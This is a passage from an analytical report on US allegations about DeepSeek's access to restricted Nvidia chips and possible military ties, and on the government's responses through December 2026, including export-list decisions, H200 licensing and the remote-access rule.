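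Moolenaar's letter of 28 January 2026 is the only one of these later allegations to quote company documents. The documents came from Nvidia and concern the H800. They describe Nvidia staff helping DeepSeek train more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". Nvidia also proposed packaging DeepSeek's model as a ready-made product for business customers, and used R1 to write some of its own low-level chip software.

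The letter from the House Select Committee on China presents this as help that undermined the export controls by letting DeepSeek get near-frontier results from weaker chips. That is a reasonable criticism of the policy, and perhaps of Nvidia. But the letter quotes no record of H100s, Blackwells or shell companies, and the documents fit Nvidia's statement that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s.

They do not settle whether DeepSeek also had other chips. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told Reuters in October 2025 that the company can't track individual resales of products it has already sold, according to NDTV. Rizzo was talking about the PLA, but the same limit would apply to any H100s that reached DeepSeek through intermediaries.

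In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a new model on Blackwell chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official quoted in June 2025 had said only that DeepSeek had "access" to H100s, which could have meant renting them lawfully in Malaysia. Inner Mongolia is in China, so any Blackwells there must have entered the country despite the US export rules.

The official who spoke in February did not explain how the government knew this. Even if true, the claim would not show that DeepSeek had used a shell company, since it could have rented the chips from a Chinese data centre whose owner had smuggled them in. The claim matches the December report on the type of chip, but the two may not be independent. The official and the journalists' sources could have relied on the same intelligence, or the published story could have influenced the official.

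The evidence that the PLA itself wants restricted American chips is firmer. The laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 made the request in a published document, and McFaul and Bresnick report hundreds of requests for advanced US-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. Reuters found that the National University of Defense Technology and a group of defence-linked universities referred to Nvidia's A100 in 35 patent applications and to Huawei's Ascend chips in 15. Reuters could not tell whether the institutions had acquired the A100s before the 2022 ban. None of this evidence involves DeepSeek buying chips or passing them to the military.

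McFaul and Bresnick argue that better chips for DeepSeek will probably mean better AI for the PLA, because DeepSeek trained its models on American chips and the PLA is seeking to use those models. Their argument applies even if DeepSeek obtained every chip lawfully and had no contact with the military. Nvidia disputes that China's military needs its products. Rizzo said that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications", and 100 Trust's Huawei-based machines show that the PLA can run DeepSeek's models without Nvidia. But running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the PLA could do without Nvidia's chips itself and still benefit from DeepSeek having them.

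## What the US government did, from June 2025 to December 2026

When Reuters asked about penalties in June 2025, the official who had accused DeepSeek said the State Department had "nothing to announce at this time". The two most relevant blacklists are the Commerce Department's Entity List and the Pentagon's 1260H list of "Chinese military companies", which restricts the Pentagon's own contracting but not exports. By the end of 2025, a government committee had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List and lawmakers had asked the Pentagon to add it to the 1260H list, but DeepSeek appears to have been on neither list at the end of 2026.

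### The Entity List decision that Commerce did not publish

The committee's approval became public on 16 June 2026, when Reuters published *Exclusive-US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*. Two people familiar with the matter said the committee had approved DeepSeek's listing in 2025 but that Commerce had not published it. A listing has no legal force until Commerce publishes it, so the approval placed no new legal restrictions on DeepSeek or its suppliers.

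Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and sometimes the Treasury, sit on the committee. It can add a company by majority vote, so the approval doesn't show that every department agreed. Reuters did not report the committee's reasons or the month of the vote, which could have come before or after the June interview. There is no public evidence that the allegation caused the vote. Through the State Department, the committee may well have seen whatever intelligence the official was relying on, but that is a guess. Anthropic and OpenAI have since accused DeepSeek of illicitly copying capabilities from their models, but Anthropic did so in 2026, too late to explain the vote.

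DeepSeek already needed a licence for H100s and Blackwells. A listing would have extended that requirement to ordinary servers, weaker chips and controlled technical help, such as Nvidia's engineers might provide. According to Reuters' June 2025 account of the rules, it would also have ended DeepSeek's freedom to rent restricted chips abroad. The PLA could still have downloaded DeepSeek's models.

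More than 100 other companies, including the memory-chip maker CXMT, were slated for listing but, like DeepSeek, had not been listed. One source said that at least 75 of the Chinese companies among them worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. Others had allegedly supplied Russian drones that were recovered in Poland. A third source said officials had also identified, but not listed, dozens of Chinese companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities.

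The delay was reportedly for diplomatic reasons. Several anonymous sources told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, had sought since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing. The public record is consistent with their account. Commerce had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade according to Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Because the freeze affected so many companies, it is weak evidence of how strong the case against DeepSeek was.

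Luck compared the list to whack-a-mole, because other companies can replace those on it and the government has to keep targeting new ones. He thought the pause was probably letting US technology reach adversaries. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, said the pause showed that "trade policy is overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". One of the anonymous sources said that American suppliers have probably heard of DeepSeek, but may have no idea what a little-known drone-parts company does until the government lists it.

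BIS did not directly answer questions about the pause or DeepSeek, but said it used many tools, including the Entity List, "on a daily basis". That is hard to reconcile with eight months without additions to the list, unless BIS meant enforcing the existing entries.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian responded the next day by accusing the United States of stretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls to suppress Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). In the quoted remarks, Lin did not address whether DeepSeek had worked for the PLA. The state-run newspaper also quoted a Chinese academic who called the reported delay "a positive signal" for relations.

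### The Pentagon's 1260H list

On 18 December 2025, nine Republican lawmakers asked the Pentagon to put DeepSeek and 16 other companies or groups on the 1260H list, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar, Crawford Lead Letter Asking Pentagon to List Deepseek* (2025). The signatories included the chairmen of the House intelligence, homeland security and China committees, whose positions may have given them access to good information.

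The letter, which the House Select Committee on China published, has only two paragraphs on DeepSeek. The first repeats what the State Department official told Reuters. Its footnote cites a Reuters story of 7 October 2025, but the claims about "large volumes" of chips and Southeast Asian shell companies come from Reuters's June reporting. The lawmakers kept the official's careful wording that DeepSeek had "sought" to use shell companies. They were less careful with the official's procurement figure, changing more than 150 references to DeepSeek into more than 150 procurement records, although some of the references in the Recorded Future count came from the same document.

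The letter's second paragraph relies on the Jamestown Foundation's research into how Chinese police use DeepSeek's models. Police use is not military use, but it can be relevant to the 1260H list. The law also covers companies affiliated with China's security services, and the Pentagon cited links to security forces or law enforcement when it listed two surveillance companies. However, the letter shows only that police use DeepSeek's models, which anyone can do, and not that DeepSeek works with the police. It therefore adds no evidence for the June allegation and is not a second source for it.

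The Pentagon published its new list on 8 June 2026. It added 65 entities, of which 17 were new parent companies and the rest subsidiaries of companies already listed, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The additions included Alibaba, Baidu and five of the companies in the lawmakers' letter: Unitree, WuXi AppTec, RoboSense, BOE and Tianma. Neither DeepSeek nor its parent fund High-Flyer appears in the Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), which gives no reason for their absence.

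There are at least three possible reasons the Pentagon did not list DeepSeek. It may have thought the evidence too weak, or it may have wanted to avoid a dispute over China's best-known AI company. The third is that the law requires a listed company to operate "directly or indirectly in the United States", whatever its ties to the PLA. According to WilmerHale, the Pentagon removed ten entities in June because they did not meet this requirement. Americans can use DeepSeek's chatbot, but it's unclear whether that counts as operating in the country.

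The Pentagon's listing decisions do not match how much the PLA uses each company's AI. Reuters had found far more military tenders referring to DeepSeek's models than to Alibaba's Qwen. Yet the Pentagon listed Alibaba and not DeepSeek, because it said Alibaba was "indirectly affiliated" with the body that oversees China's state-owned companies and affiliated with the industry ministry. Scott Kennedy of CSIS complained to The Wire China (2026) that the Pentagon had not explained what "affiliated" means. With criteria this loose, the list is poor evidence of whether DeepSeek has military ties or whether Alibaba works directly for the PLA.

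Being listed also had fairly limited practical effects. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing, renewing or extending procurement contracts with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 a similar ban will cover many of their products sold by other suppliers. Kennedy said the list had "very limited material consequences" for the moment. That may help explain why the administration was willing to add Alibaba a few weeks after President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, while reportedly holding back Entity List additions that would have cut off trade.

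The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, names DeepSeek and High-Flyer and generally requires the Pentagon to keep their AI off its systems. This protects American military data from DeepSeek but does not address DeepSeek's chips or its alleged work for the PLA.

### Licensed sales of the H200

On 8 December 2025, ten days before the lawmakers sent their letter, Trump announced that he would loosen chip controls and let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 has about the same processing power as the H100, with more and faster memory. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial for chips of this class with case-by-case review.

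Nvidia and others who favour sales argue that Chinese companies will build AI either way. If they can't buy from Nvidia, they will buy Huawei's chips and write their software for them, and Huawei will use the revenue to make better chips. On this view, selling a chip one generation behind Blackwell keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

Opponents reply that China's AI developers lack computing power more than anything else, and that selling it to them gives away the main American advantage. DeepSeek's chief executive had named the chip bans as the company's problem. McFaul and Bresnick's argument that better chips for DeepSeek probably mean better AI for the PLA also applies.

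Much of the disagreement depends on how many good chips Huawei can make. If Huawei can meet Chinese demand, H200s would mostly replace its chips, and the dependence argument is fairly strong. Otherwise, most H200s would add to China's total computing power. The dependence argument also holds only if Beijing lets its companies remain dependent, which it has good reason not to do.

The decision did not legalise anything DeepSeek might have done earlier, and an H100 that reached China without a licence in 2024 was still contraband in 2026. But it made the government's position awkward, because officials were accusing DeepSeek of smuggling chips while offering to license a slightly better chip than the H100 to other Chinese buyers. The government would normally have refused a licence to a company on the Entity List, but DeepSeek was not on it.

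### The November 2026 rule on remote access

In June 2025 the official complained that DeepSeek was seeking access to data centres in Southeast Asia, which was generally lawful. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said in a 2009 advisory opinion that its export rules did not cover computing power provided through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The government closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect.

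The rule has two main parts. Under the first, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will review applications case by case.

If a data centre starts selling that much computing power to Chinese companies after the chips arrive, its owner or operator must also get a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

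Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption would not cover DeepSeek training a language model.

BIS measures "significant" in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold is 12 million, added up across a data centre or a group of linked data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800:

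12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have about the same processing power per chip as H100s, so a rented cluster of that size would be 2.7 times the threshold. But a data centre could still rent DeepSeek 750 H100s without triggering this part of the rule, and V3's declared 2.788 million GPU-hours would take about five months on those chips. The rule therefore makes it much harder to train a frontier model on rented chips, but a model like V3 could still be trained. A company could also try to spread its work over several unconnected data centres, though training one model across them would be difficult.

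Under the second part, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, all of which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

This is closer to the official's claim about shell companies. In June 2025, a genuinely Malaysian buyer needed no licence, so a shell company could try to pass for one. Now even a buyer that looks Malaysian needs a licence, which gives BIS a chance to investigate before the chips leave. Someone could set up the shell company in a country the requirement doesn't cover, but BIS can add countries, and it threatens consequences, including import restrictions, for those that tolerate evasion.

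The table applies both parts to H100s in Malaysia.

| Case | June 2025 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the chips to a Malaysian-owned data centre with no Chinese customers | No licence needed | Licence needed because of the location |
| Selling them to a US-owned data centre with no Chinese customers | No licence needed | No licence needed if the exporter meets the reporting requirements |
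| Selling them to a data centre that will rent 2,000 of them to DeepSeek | Generally no licence needed | Licence needed, even if a US company owns the data centre |
| Continuing to rent DeepSeek 2,000 chips that were already there | Generally lawful | Data centre must get a licence by 17 February 2027 |
| Renting 2,000 existing chips to a Chinese online shop for product recommendations | Generally lawful | Exempt |

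In each case the exporter or the data centre is responsible for the licence, and DeepSeek would not have to apply for one just because it rented the chips. The government also no longer has to show that the customer works for the military. DeepSeek's headquarters being in Hangzhou is enough, so whether the official's military allegation is true now matters much less for remote access above the threshold.

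Morrison Foerster says the rule also contains "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals involving remote access by Chinese companies. BIS might therefore argue that some of those deals were already illegal, though its own opinions of 2009 and 2014 would make that argument hard to win.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. This is an odd statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. Together with the reports about Kessler, it suggests that the pressure for tighter controls came at least partly from outside the Commerce Department.

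### Megaspeed

On 25 November 2026, six days after the remote-access rule took effect, BIS added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List. The best known is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

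BIS's stated reason for listing the seven companies was a "significant risk" that they were, or would become, involved in diverting advanced chips, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), a blog post on the rule. BIS did not say that they had diverted chips. The same interagency committee that had reportedly approved listing DeepSeek made the decision. BIS can evidently list a company because of what it might do, so the government would not have needed to prove the June 2025 allegations to list DeepSeek.

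Commerce opened the investigation in 2024, long before the listing, and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, the month of the State Department official's interview, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US agents inspected a site with Singaporean police. The Justice Department later took over the criminal part of the investigation, but Bot Mutiny found no reports of charges. Megaspeed said the claims in earlier press reports were not supported by verifiable evidence.

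Another of the seven, Singapore-based Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to CNBC. Alibaba denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips and said it would pursue all legal avenues.

Megaspeed, a Southeast Asian company that buys large numbers of Nvidia chips, some of which may end up in China, resembles the shell companies the official described in June 2025. But the official never named those companies, and the published reasons for Megaspeed's listing do not mention DeepSeek. DeepSeek was not one of the seven companies listed, and no announcement of its own listing had surfaced by early December 2026.
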